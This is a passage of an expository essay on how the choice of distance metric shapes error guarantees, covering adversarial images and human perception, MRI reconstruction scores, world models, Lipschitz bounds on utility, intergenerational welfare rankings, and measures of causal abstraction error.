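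The effect is much weaker at very small distances. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of one photograph and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The maximum change to any pixel varied by trial, from 2 to 16 levels out of 255. The alterations shifted people's choices by a few percentage points, and larger ones had more effect.

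The usual limit for colour photographs is 8 levels out of 255, and more recent work suggests that even this is sometimes too loose. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) classes 727 of 2,629 attacked images as invalid because too few people could still label them correctly. For 39% of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake as the network. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports that a lecture audience mistook an altered image of a house for a road and an altered image of the sea for a mountain, though both changes were within the limit. This evidence is informal, since it covers only two images and the audience chose from a short list of answers.

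If small pixel changes can carry meaning, training a classifier to ignore them need not make it classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using 1,008 generated images, each designed to make two robust classifiers disagree. Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' answers. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed to divide it from another. The average had to be close to 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with whichever answer a person gives. The results from 17 other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the images, are a better test. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

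Even people don't always agree on what an image shows. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 20,000 deliberately ambiguous images of digits and had 246 people label them. People's answers varied noticeably for more than half of the images. For images like these, a metric built from human labels would depend on whose labels it used.

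### Scans, games and captions

Some brain scans come close to the bedroom example. To shorten a scan, a hospital can take fewer measurements and have a trained model fill in the rest of the image. Researchers often judge such models by PSNR, a score in decibels computed from the mean squared pixel error. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* that erasing a 100 mm³ infarct, a patch of dead tissue about 5 mm across, changes the whole scan's score by about 0.03 decibels, which corresponds to a change of about 0.7% in the mean squared error.

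They reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both a score of this kind and a human reader's assessment of the same images. Their calculation relies on a particular model of the errors, and they say it shows only that a lesion can vanish without much effect on the score, not that this happens often. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) explains that the effect can be small because the correctly restored parts of an image dominate any score for the whole.

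*Events, Not Pixels* (Liu and Tang, 2026) measured how much prediction errors matter for decisions in world models, which predict the coming frames of a video game so that a program can plan its moves. Liu and Tang replaced some of the predicted steps with real ones and checked how much closer the predicted total reward came to the true one. The steps around a reward or the end of a game had slightly less pixel error than other steps, with a median ratio of 0.85, but replacing them removed a median of 70% of the error in total reward. When they instead replaced the same number of steps, chosen for having the largest pixel errors, this removed 15%, slightly less than the 17% removed by replacing steps at random.

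People seem to judge scenes largely by meaning, which gives developers some reason to use a semantic metric. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) showed people a photograph and then, after five seconds, either the same photograph or a generated version of it. The best predictor of whether people mistook a generated version for the original was how well the two images' high-level semantic features matched.

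But the distances available in practice may not behave like the semantic metric in the bedroom. Liu and Tang also chose steps by LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed with a neural network, and that removed 15% of the error too. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, tested 22 models that turn images and captions into embeddings, lists of numbers that should be close together when the meanings match. They edited one detail of a scene at a time, such as the colour of a tin or the number of objects, which changed 8% of the pixels on average. Each model then had to match the original and edited images to their captions, and all 22 did no better than chance. If the detail is whether a person is breathing, a metric of this kind could fail in the same way as the pixel metric. (How embeddings acquire their distances is a question for a later section.)

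### When no Lipschitz constant exists

The bedroom example has only three outcomes, all a positive distance apart, so L is finite and a strict enough threshold always protects the sleeper. With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no finite L.

Suppose a stranded hiker receives a share x of a day's water ration, between 0 and 1, and has utility u(x) = √x, so the first sips are worth the most. Going from 0 to 0.01 raises utility by 0.1, or 10 per unit of distance. Going from 0 to 0.0001 raises it by 0.01, or 100 per unit. In general, going from 0 to x raises utility by 1/√x per unit, which grows without limit as x approaches 0, so u is not Lipschitz under the usual distance |x − y|.

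It is Lipschitz under the distance √|x − y|, with L = 1. To see this, take x ≥ y and square the utility gap:

(√x − √y)² = x + y − 2√(xy) ≤ x + y − 2y = x − y.

The inequality holds because √(xy) is at least y. The new distance is a metric, since √(a + b) is never more than √a + √b. A sequence of amounts converges to a limit under the new metric exactly when it does under the usual one.

Changing the metric does not make the hiker's utilities easier to predict. For any transport plan, the average of √|x − y| is at most the square root of the average of |x − y|. If W is the old Wasserstein distance, the new distance and the error in expected utility are therefore both at most √W. A forecast with W = 0.0001 could still be off by 0.01 in expected utility. Making this limit ten times smaller requires a W one hundred times smaller.

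A sudden jump in utility is worse. Let x be the dose of a drug as a multiple of the lethal dose, and let u be 1 for doses below 1 and 0 for doses of 1 or more. The doses 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge to 1. Under any metric with the usual notion of convergence, their distances from 1 shrink to zero, while the utility gap stays at 1. The ratio grows without limit, so u is Lipschitz under no such metric. A model that predicts a dose just below 1 when the true dose is 1 can be as close to the truth as we like and still make the largest possible error in utility. So no threshold above zero gives any protection. (The student who cared only about the pass mark had a utility function of this kind.)

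Real doses have less abrupt effects. If the chance of death rises steadily from 0 at a dose of 0.9 to 1 at a dose of 1.1, expected utility falls by 5 per unit of dose over that range, so L = 5.

The discrete metric avoids the problem by giving up the usual notion of convergence. As with the walker, L is then the largest utility gap, which is 1 here. But if the true dose is 0.5, this metric treats predictions of 0.5001 and 2 as equally wrong.

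### Adding the utility to the metric

Another repair works for any utility function. Start with a metric d and define

d′(x,y) = d(x,y) + |u(x) − u(y)|.

This is still a metric, because both terms are symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, and the first is zero only when x and y are the same outcome. The utility gap is one of the two terms, so it cannot exceed the total, which means u has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

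For the hiker, this doesn't change which sequences converge, because √x has no jumps. For the drug, it moves doses on opposite sides of the lethal dose more than 1 apart and leaves all other distances unchanged, so the doses 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on no longer converge to 1, as the argument about convergence requires. In the bedroom, adding the utility gaps to the pixel distances gives 1.02 for A and B, 0.61 for A and C, and 1.60 for B and C. A model that meets the 0.01 threshold can now mistake B for A at most 1% of the time.

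The repair works only because the designer already knows the utilities and has added their differences to the metric. Anyone who has both metrics can subtract the original distances from the repaired ones to get |u(x) − u(y)| for every pair of outcomes. As shown earlier, this determines u up to its sign and an added constant.

A term added for one patient may also do nothing for anyone else. If another patient cares only about pain relief, which begins abruptly at a dose of 0.3, their utility function jumps there and needs its own term. If a designer wants to protect everyone who might have a jump at any dose, however small, then some possible patient's jump lies between any two different doses. The largest utility gap across these patients is therefore always 1 for two different doses, so the added term is the discrete metric.

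Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance between images that is aligned with people's labels is as hard as the labelling task. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. With such a distance and one labelled example of each digit, a program could label any new digit correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

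Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tried a repair of this kind on world models. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them, such as the agent's position, matter for the task. Two models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other, but the agent reached the goal 97% of the time when planning with one and only 37% with the other. The worse model's errors were mainly in the six numbers that matter for the task.

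Wang and colleagues then weighted the error in each number by how much changing that number alters the best policy's expected reward, so the other six numbers got a weight of zero. Across 55 models, the weighted error had a rank correlation of −0.84 with planning success, compared with −0.25 for total error. But they could calculate these weights only because they knew the rewards exactly, and they report a negative result for weights estimated from a learned model. The weights are also specific to one task. When the team changed the task so that a previously irrelevant colour decided which of two goals was safe, the ranking of models with the same total error reversed.

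## Can the choice of a metric rule out an ethical principle?

When there are infinitely many outcomes, a metric can exclude some values even without a limit on L, as it excluded the sudden jump in utility at a lethal dose. Economists have found cases in which a metric excludes the moral principle that every generation's welfare counts equally.

Here an outcome is a stream, an infinite sequence x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) in which x_t is the welfare of generation t on a scale from 0 to 1. A planner's ranking of streams should meet three conditions. The Pareto condition requires that a stream is better than another if it gives some generation more welfare and none less. Equal treatment requires that swapping the welfare of two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse. Continuity requires that if a sequence of streams, each at least as good as y, converges to z in the chosen metric, then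 z is also at least as good as y, and likewise with "at most as good".

Continuity is a weaker requirement than a Lipschitz condition. Any ranking that comes from a utility function with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, so the Lipschitz condition excludes every ranking that continuity excludes.

### A metric that discounts the future

Suppose the planner measures the distance between two streams by

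d(x,y) = the sum over all t of 2^(−t) × |x_t − y_t|.

Let e_n be the stream that gives one unit of welfare to generation n and nothing to anyone else. Its distance from the all-zero stream is 2^(−n), so e_n converges to the all-zero stream as n grows. Equal treatment makes each e_n exactly as good as e₁, because a single swap turns one into the other. Continuity then makes the all-zero stream at least as good as e₁. But e₁ gives the first generation more and nobody less, so the Pareto demand makes it better, and no ranking can meet all three demands.

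The proof works even if the planner cannot compare every pair of streams. It also works if we replace 2^(−t) with 0.999^t, or with any other positive weights that have a finite total, because such weights shrink towards zero.

Even without the Pareto demand, a planner who accepts equal treatment and continuity under this metric must be indifferent between all streams, including universal misery and universal bliss. If welfare in a stream is zero after some generation, swaps can move all its welfare as far into the future as we like. The results converge to the all-zero stream, so continuity makes the two streams equally good. Every other stream is the limit of such streams, since we can cut it off at later and later generations. By continuity, it is also as good as the all-zero stream. Shinotsuka (1997), in *Equity, continuity, and myopia*, proves a similar result for a notion of convergence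 called the Mackey topology.

### Measuring by the largest difference

The planner could instead define the distance between two streams as the largest difference in any one generation (strictly, the supremum). Then every e_n is at distance 1 from the all-zero stream, so the sequence doesn't converge to that stream, and the proof above fails.

This metric does allow equal treatment. A planner could rank streams by the welfare of the worst-off generation, or by the greatest lower bound if no generation is worst off. Swapping two generations' welfare levels doesn't change that number, and it differs between two streams by no more than the largest difference between them, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The ranking is not Paretian, though, because it ignores gains to anyone better off than the worst-off.

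Restoring the full Pareto demand brings the conflict back. A stream that Estevan, Maura and Valero (2024), in *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity*, construct gives a short proof:

x = (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 1, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, …).

After the first two generations, x consists of blocks in which welfare climbs from 0 to 1 in n equal steps, for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Let x′ be the same stream with the first generation raised from 0 to 1, which makes it better than x. For each n, another stream, y_n, is made from x by swaps that give the first generation the 1 at the end of block n, shift the rest of that block one place later, and put the first generation's 0 in the gap at the start of the block. Because swaps alone turn x into y_n, the two streams are equally good. y_n differs from x′ only in that n generations have 1/n less, so the largest difference is 1/n, and y_n converges to x′ as n grows.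 By continuity, x′ is then no better than x, which contradicts the Pareto demand.

The theorem appeared much earlier. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, considered both the largest-difference metric and the product topology, under which streams converge if each generation's welfare does. (When welfare lies between 0 and 1, this is the same as convergence in the weighted metric.) Diamond's result for the largest-difference metric is that no complete and transitive ranking of streams with welfare from 0 to 1 meets the three demands. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, notes that Diamond credits this result to Yaari. Alcantud (2012), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, states the theorem for the product topology with a weaker condition than the full Pareto demand, requiring only that a stream be better if every generation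 has more, and at least as good if every generation has at least as much.

A preference for equality can also conflict with continuity. In *Continuity and Egalitarianism in the Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2007) consider the stream 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., which sums to 2. If the first n generations share their welfare equally, each has less than 2/n and later generations have even less. As n grows, the shared streams therefore converge to the all-zero stream under the largest-difference metric. If such sharing never makes things worse, continuity implies that the all-zero stream is no worse than the original, in which everyone had more. Hara and colleagues also prove that no ranking without cycles can be continuous under this metric if it counts every transfer from a better-off generation to a worse-off one as an improvement, provided the transfer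 doesn't reverse their positions. This result doesn't require any Pareto condition.

### Adding up the differences

Both impossibility proofs fail if the planner measures the distance between two streams by adding up their differences in each generation, without weights, and capping the total at 1. Swaps move welfare between generations without changing the total. Since x′ contains one more unit than x, any stream made from x by finitely many swaps differs from x′ by at least one unit in total, so no sequence of such streams can converge to x′.

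| Streams compared | Weighted metric | Largest difference | Total difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unit for generation n, and nothing for anyone | 2^(−n) | 1 | 1 |
| One unit shared equally by the first n generations, and nothing for anyone | less than 1/n | 1/n | 1 |
| y_n and x′ | less than 1/n | 1/n | 1 |

Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that some complete ranking of streams with welfare from 0 to 1 meets all three demands under this metric. Banerjee and Mitra (2008) then looked for other metrics with this property. Their test, as Estevan and colleagues report it, applies to a class of metrics that includes the three above. A metric in this class allows a Paretian, equal-treating and continuous ranking only if the all-zero stream is some positive distance from the set of all streams whose welfare adds up to 1. The second row of the table shows that the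 weighted and largest-difference metrics fail this test. The endless version of straight-line distance also fails, because one unit shared equally by 100 generations is only 0.1 from the all-zero stream, and one unit shared by 10,000 is only 0.01 from it. Within this class, no metric that allows such a ranking makes more sequences converge than Svensson's does.

Nobody can write down the ranking that Svensson proved to exist. Lauwers and Zame independently proved that no complete ranking that is Paretian and treats generations equally has an explicit description. The existence of such a ranking depends on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. In the 2014 survey, Lauwers argues that only rules someone can state belong in an ethical debate, and so prefers to give up completeness. This objection applies whatever the metric, so it is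 a reason to doubt that dropping continuity would give planners a usable complete ranking.

Passing Banerjee and Mitra's test also doesn't guarantee that every equal-treating ranking is continuous. In an example adapted from Estevan and colleagues, a planner first minimises the number of generations whose welfare is below 0.5, a level that covers basic needs. Everyone from the third generation on has welfare 1. If the first two generations are both below 0.5, however slightly, the planner would rather have one at 0.5 and the other at 0, since only one then falls short. Once both reach 0.5, neither falls short and the preference reverses. The total difference between the first two generations' welfare and 0.5 shrinks to zero as they approach that level, so the ranking is not continuous under any of the three metrics.

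Estevan and colleagues prove that a ranking is continuous exactly when the chosen notion of convergence is at least as strict as one generated by the ranking itself. The discrete metric is always strict enough, because under it a sequence converges only if it eventually stops changing. Every ranking is therefore continuous under the discrete metric, so requiring continuity rules none out.

### Continuity and impatience

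A metric can also force a planner to be impatient, even without a requirement of equal treatment. Brown and Lewis (1981), in *Myopic Economic Agents*, call an agent myopic if, whenever they prefer x to y, they still prefer x after y receives a bonus that starts far enough in the future. Every complete ranking of streams with welfare from 0 to 1 that is continuous under the weighted metric has this property. A bonus that starts after generation n moves y by at most 2^(−n), so for large enough n the improved stream is close enough to y to remain worse than x.

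For a Paretian planner, this means that giving 0.01 to the first generation and nothing to anyone else is better than giving full welfare to every generation after some generation n. The metric doesn't determine n. The smallest n that works is 8 if the planner adds up welfare with weights 2^(−t), and 917 if the weights are 0.99^t. Both rankings are continuous under the weighted metric, but the second planner's weighted sum has no finite Lipschitz constant. Giving one unit to generation n adds 0.99^n to that sum but moves the outcome a distance of only 2^(−n), and the ratio grows without limit as n increases. The Wasserstein guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a planner who discounts the future more slowly than the metric does.

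Brown and Lewis's own theorem covers bounded consumption streams. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026) explain in *Future-blindness and the product topology* that the theorem identifies the strictest notion of convergence, within a broad class, under which every continuous preference is myopic. This is convergence in the Mackey topology, which economists had already used to prove that markets with infinitely many goods have an equilibrium.

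Andrade and colleagues show that the product topology is more demanding when consumption has no ceiling, because sufficiently late bonuses must then not reverse a continuous preference, even if the bonuses grow with the delay. This excludes some ordinary discounting, such as a sum with weights 2^(−t). Suppose everyone after generation n receives 2^n and everyone else receives nothing. As n grows, each generation's consumption converges to zero, but the discounted sum is always 1.

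A metric can also bias rankings toward later generations. If a pseudometric puts two streams at distance zero whenever they agree from some generation onwards, then every continuous ranking ignores any finite number of early generations. *Hyperopic topologies on l∞* studies agents of this kind, who value only the long run.

### Is continuity only a convenience?

A planner who wants to keep equal treatment might reply that continuity is only a mathematical convenience and should give way. Andrade and colleagues point out that under the product topology, a continuous ranking always has a best option among those a budget allows. But suppose only one generation can fell a tree, and felling it in generation n yields n/(n + 1) units of welfare. A Paretian planner who treats generations equally would always rather wait one more generation, but never felling the tree is the worst option, so there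 is no best one. Under the weighted metric, a continuous ranking must have a best option here, so a Paretian planner with such a ranking must be impatient enough to have some generation fell the tree, even though waiting would yield more.

Koopmans, whose work Diamond continued, had a better reason for continuity. According to Lauwers's survey, it was that a small change in a prospect should not drastically change its rank. This is reasonable if we know which changes are small. With n = 100, moving from x′ to y_n takes 0.01 from each of 100 generations. Someone who judges a change by the largest loss to any one generation will call this small, but someone who adds up the losses will call it a whole unit, the same as taking everything from one generation. The choice between the largest-difference and total-difference metrics depends on this ethical disagreement, which mathematics cannot settle.

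Svensson held that continuity "also reflects a value judgement" when the horizon is infinite, and this seems right. Lauwers (1997), in *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, goes further and calls the content of continuity "manipulable", since endless streams have no natural notion of convergence and different aims favour different notions. The weighted metric provides a poor argument against equal treatment because it already gives later generations less weight. Diamond's theorem for the largest-difference metric is more informative, since that metric treats all generations alike and the conflict still appears.

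The impossibility proofs require infinitely many generations. With a finite number of generations T, total welfare is Paretian, treats everyone equally and is continuous under all three metrics, so none of them strictly excludes the principle. But a small distance limits the error in total welfare much more tightly under some metrics than others. The Lipschitz constant of total welfare is 2^T under the weighted metric, T under the largest-difference metric, and 1 if we add up the differences without the cap. For 20 generations, these constants are 1,048,576, 20 and 1. A developer who wants to limit the error in expected total welfare to 0.1 could accept a model within a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 of the truth under the uncapped sum, but would need a distance of about one ten-millionth under the weighted metric.

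## Who chooses the distance when one causal model stands in for another?

Scientists often replace a detailed causal model with a simpler one and need to know how much accuracy they have lost. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the variables that influence it and from background conditions set outside the model. An intervention sets one or more variables to chosen values and leaves the other equations unchanged, so scientists can use the model to predict the effects of an action.

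In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) use the climate of the equatorial Pacific as their main example. The detailed model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid, and wind influences temperature. The simple model has one variable for the wind and one for the temperature pattern. One value of the temperature variable is El Niño, a period of unusual warmth. An abstraction map takes each state of the detailed model to a state of the simple one. Many different sets of grid temperatures count as El Niño, and the map discards the differences between them.

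### Two routes to one prediction

Suppose someone could set the winds. One way to predict the result in the simple model's terms is to run the detailed model with the new winds and translate the temperatures it produces. The other is to translate the winds first and run the simple model. If the two routes always agree, the simple model is an exact abstraction. When Chalupka and colleagues built a simple model of this kind in 2016, the routes agreed only roughly, which Beckers and colleagues think is the normal case in science. They therefore define the error as

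the largest d(τ(result in the detailed model), result in the simple model)

over all allowed interventions and background conditions, where τ is the abstraction map and d is a ground metric on the simple model's states. (The background conditions need translating too, and the definition uses whichever translation makes the error smallest.) If the simple model predicts 0.6°C of warming where the detailed one gives 0.8°C, and no other case has a wider gap, the error is 0.2.

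If someone's utility function on the simple model's states has Lipschitz constant L under d, they misjudge any intervention by at most L times this error, as with the Wasserstein guarantee.

When the background conditions are uncertain, Beckers and colleagues offer two ways to measure the error for each intervention, and still take the largest error across interventions as the overall error. One is the average distance between the two models' results. The other is the probability that the distance reaches some chosen level, which suits people who worry about serious errors but can tolerate small ones. The two measures can rank models differently. A model that is always off by 0.2 has a larger average error than one that is off by 10 in 1% of cases and otherwise exact, which has an average error of 0.1. But if only errors of 1 or more count as serious, the second model is worse, because it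 makes serious errors 1% of the time and the first never does.

### Weights that stand for importance

Beckers and colleagues call a metric on states "typically straightforward to define", because we can compare the two states variable by variable. They add that the right choice depends on the application, since researchers looking at the same data may care about different parts of it. Their example has five variables, of which the third is gender and the fourth is height, and a distance of the form

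d(x,y) = √(w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + … + w₅(x₅ − y₅)²).

The weights "represent the importance (to the researcher)" of the variables. A researcher who doesn't mind wrong predictions about gender can set w₃ to 0. One who cares about gender but not height can set w₃ to 1 and w₄ to 0.

Suppose model G sometimes gets a person's gender wrong, which is a difference of 1 if the researcher codes gender as 0 or 1, and gets everything else right. Model H is sometimes off by 2 cm on height and gets everything else right. If w₃ is the weight on gender and w₄ the weight on height, the error is √w₃ for G and 2√w₄ for H.

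| Weight on gender | Weight on height | Error of model G | Error of model H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Swapping the weights reverses the ranking of H and G. With a tolerance of 2.5, a researcher who uses weights of 9 and 1 accepts H and rejects G, and one who uses 1 and 9 does the opposite. The two researchers agree on every fact about both models, so more data would not resolve their disagreement.

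Setting every weight to 1 doesn't settle the comparison either, because the result then depends on the units. G has the larger error whenever w₃ is more than four times w₄, but that threshold of four applies only when height is measured in centimetres. With both weights at 1, H looks worse. If the researcher records height in inches instead, H's error is about 0.8 and G looks worse.

The weights in this example represent importance by definition, so they are unusually direct evidence that people choose metrics because of what they care about. But they represent importance to the researcher, who may not be the person the prediction affects. If the researcher gives gender a weight of 0.0001, two people who differ only in gender are 0.01 apart. For someone whose utility differs by 1 between those two outcomes, L is at least 100, the same problem as with the pixel metric in the bedroom.

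A weight of exactly 0 is worse because it turns the metric into a pseudometric, and Beckers and colleagues require a true metric. They prove that the error is zero if and only if the simple model is an exact abstraction. This fails with no weight on gender, because a model that gets everyone's gender wrong also has an error of zero. No finite L then exists for anyone who cares about gender, so they have no guarantee.

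Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance open. That seems right for a general theory, but it means other people can learn little from a reported error unless they also know the weights.

### Close in detail, far apart in summary

A simplification often has two stages. To get from molecules to the ideal gas law, a physicist can first assume the molecules collide without friction, which is an approximation, and then replace their kinetic energies with a temperature, which is an abstraction. Each level of description has its own metric, so the order of the stages matters.

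If the abstraction comes first and is exact, and the physicist then adjusts the simple model by at most α, the total error is at most α. If the approximation comes first, Beckers and colleagues prove only a limit of k × α. The factor k is the largest ratio, over all interventions and background conditions, of the distance after translation to the distance before it. This makes k a Lipschitz constant for the abstraction map, at least on the states that come up. They warn that the two distances may in general be "unrelated".

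Suppose the simple climate model records only whether average warming has reached 0.5°C, and the distance between its two answers is 1. Two detailed models that predict warming of 0.49°C and 0.51°C are 0.02 apart in the detailed metric, but the abstraction map sends them to opposite answers, so k is at least 50. Conversely, two temperature maps with their warm and cold patches swapped may be far apart in the detailed metric but have the same average, so their distance in the simple model is zero.

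A modeller can keep k at 1 or below by making the detailed distance between any two states at least as large as the distance between their translations. This is the condition for protecting a utility function, with the abstraction map in place of u. In the climate example, the modeller must then put 0.49°C and 0.51°C at least 1 apart in the detailed metric. Whoever picked the 0.5°C threshold for the simple model has therefore also set part of the detailed model's metric.

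### Can we do without a metric on outcomes?

In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) accept that an adjustable metric has the obvious advantage that it can capture the aspects of a model that are of interest. But they have two objections to requiring one.

The first is that the metric applies to the simple model's variables, so researchers who are still looking for good variables have to decide how important each candidate is as soon as they invent it. The second is that choosing a metric takes detailed knowledge of the system and of what the model is for. Researchers who know the task can skip the metric and check directly whether the simple model recommends good actions. If they don't know the task, they have no basis for choosing a metric and need a measure that picks out models useful for many tasks.

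The first objection is a good one, especially for a computer search through thousands of candidate abstractions. The second doesn't account for the cases in between. The designer of a weather app may know that all users dislike getting wet and that some also hate carrying umbrellas, without knowing what any one user will decide. The designer can't test the app on a single task but does know something about the gaps between utilities. The metric d_U described earlier uses that kind of knowledge.

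Rischel and Weichwald's alternative is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin toss determines which of two distributions an outcome is drawn from, the divergence is the average information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. The distance is a metric on distributions and does not require distances between outcomes.

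One way to measure the error of an abstraction is to choose an intervention in the simple model, carry out a matching intervention in the detailed model, translate the result into the simple model's terms and compare it with the simple model's prediction. The error is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance between the translated result and the prediction across all interventions. One simple intervention can match many detailed ones, so the modeller also has to say how likely each of these is. For instance, if a model replaces two kinds of cholesterol with their total, its error depends on which diets the modeller thinks people might use to lower that total.

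They mainly want errors to add up sensibly when someone simplifies a model in steps. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. One step removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and the next step removes that of the first. With both machines at their top setting, the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives errors of 0.22 and 0.39 for the steps, but 1.52 for the final model against the original. The temperature is above its lowest value 39% of the time in the original model and about 1% of the time in the final one. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give 1.2%.) The Jensen–Shannon distance gives errors of 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 for the whole, which is less than the sum of the two steps' errors.

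This is a good reason to avoid the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but not to avoid ground metrics. Rischel and Weichwald point out that Wasserstein errors also add up, as long as no translation between models increases a distance (that is, k is at most 1). In their example of a translation that breaks this requirement, only the distance between two outcomes changes, from 1 to 2, and the error doubles.

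### What the alternative leaves to the modeller

Rischel and Weichwald say that their measure "evades the arbitrary choice of a metric on the outcome space". It avoids part of that choice, since no one has to weigh a difference in gender against a difference in height, and measuring height in inches changes nothing as long as the model still distinguishes the same heights.

But the measure also ignores how far apart outcomes are. In the bedroom example, suppose the person is asleep. One model gives a 5% probability that they are dead, and another gives a 5% probability that someone has repainted the walls. Both are at a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.16 from the truth, although the error in expected utility is 0.05 for the first and 0.0005 for the second.

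For any utility function that runs from 0 to 1, the error in expected utility is at most about 1.18 times the Jensen–Shannon distance. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the bedroom example, the limit is 0.19 for both models. The limit holds for every agent with such a utility function but is far too loose for almost all of them, as one would expect of a measure that, like the discrete metric, treats all different outcomes alike.

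The modeller must still decide which outcomes count as different. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of a thermometer read once a day and rounded to two digits. Choosing that variable, they write, fixes which states of the world count as indistinguishable. Any two states that the abstraction map merges are at distance zero, whatever measure the modeller applies afterwards. The model that keeps only total cholesterol treats a patient with 100 units of the harmful kind and 60 of the protective kind the same as one with 130 and 30. Its error can therefore be low even though it discards a difference that someone cares about.

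In the gender and height example, the error depends on which variables the modeller keeps and how they round them. With both variables and no rounding, models G and H each have an error of 1, because each sometimes predicts an outcome that differs from the true one. If the modeller drops gender, G's error falls to 0. If they keep gender and round heights down to a multiple of 10 cm, a prediction of 173 cm for someone who is 171 cm tall becomes correct, although 171 cm for someone who is 169 cm tall is still wrong. The choice of variables and rounding now determines which differences matter, as the weights did before, but less precisely. A researcher with a metric can specify that gender matters a quarter as much as height, whereas under the Jensen–Shannon distance a difference either counts in full or doesn't count.

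The modeller can't leave this decision to the measure, because models that make fewer distinctions tend to score better on it. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) give the extreme case in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, where a laboratory has a detailed model of smoking and lung cancer. One simple model, which links smoking to a health index, has an error of about 0.385. Another has an error of exactly 0 because it has only one possible state, which also makes it useless.

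### What later measures choose

Zennaro and colleagues keep the Jensen–Shannon distance because errors add up under it, and mention Wasserstein distances as an alternative. They object that Rischel and Weichwald's type of error "may not properly capture the priorities of an agent", so they vary what the distance compares. Their consistency measure compares predictions in the simple model's terms, as Rischel and Weichwald's error does. Their information-loss measure compares predictions in the detailed model's terms, after translating the simple model's prediction back into them. Two further measures start from interventions in the simple model.

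They tested the first two measures on a simulated laboratory, using each to choose an abstraction from the same candidates. One task was to use a health index to decide who needs further examination. With the abstraction chosen using the consistency measure, the detailed and simple models put 60.7% and 60.0% of non-smokers, respectively, at one value of the index. With the information-loss measure, the shares were 41.3% and 49.8%. The other task was to predict car accidents by feeding the simple model's output back into the detailed model. For smokers, the detailed model alone gave a probability of 76.6%, compared with 68.0% using the information-loss abstraction and 34.1% using the consistency abstraction. Each abstraction was therefore better at one task, even though the distance was the same throughout.

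Zennaro and colleagues found that the set of interventions used to choose an abstraction also matters. When the task was to predict lung cancer after changes to a person's environment, an abstraction chosen to do well on a broad set of interventions was off by 22 to 28 percentage points, while one chosen on a narrower set suited to the task was off by 12 to 18. They conclude that people should choose both the measure and the set of interventions to fit their aims. Beckers and colleagues said something similar about weights.

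In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) look for abstraction maps that still work when background conditions change. They search for the map with the smallest worst-case error across all changes within a fixed Wasserstein distance. Their definition of error doesn't specify how to compare distributions, but their method requires a specific choice. In most of their experiments, they sum the squared differences over all the simple model's variables. When the distributions are Gaussian, they use a Wasserstein distance based on Euclidean distance.

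Both amount to Beckers and colleagues' formula with every weight set to 1. Recording one variable in millimetres instead of centimetres would make its squared errors count 100 times as much, and could change which background shift is worst. This dependence on units also makes the results hard to compare across problems. With the best settings, the average error was 268 on data from battery manufacturing and 48 on images of coloured digits, but the units differ, so these numbers don't show which abstraction is better. Felekis and colleagues do discuss priorities among interventions, noting that some policies matter more than others because of their cost or the chance that anyone will adopt them, and that a modeller can weight interventions accordingly.

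Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They built ten pairs of models, each with a detailed and a simple version, of systems including a gas, a predator–prey population and a 1970s microprocessor. Experts agree that the simple model in each pair is right. The researchers then broke the models in known ways and checked whether more than thirty measures distinguished valid abstractions from invalid ones.

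Six further tests used faults that are hard to detect. In one, a variable doubles its input and the next adds 3. The faulty simple model triples the input instead and corrects for this in the next step, so its final answers are right unless someone intervenes on the middle variable. In another, two variables that the simple model omits can switch the output on, but only when something disturbs them. Only one family of measures caught all six faults. It compares the two models under interventions, as Beckers and colleagues do, and also disturbs the omitted variables to see whether the output changes. About 30 interventions were usually enough.

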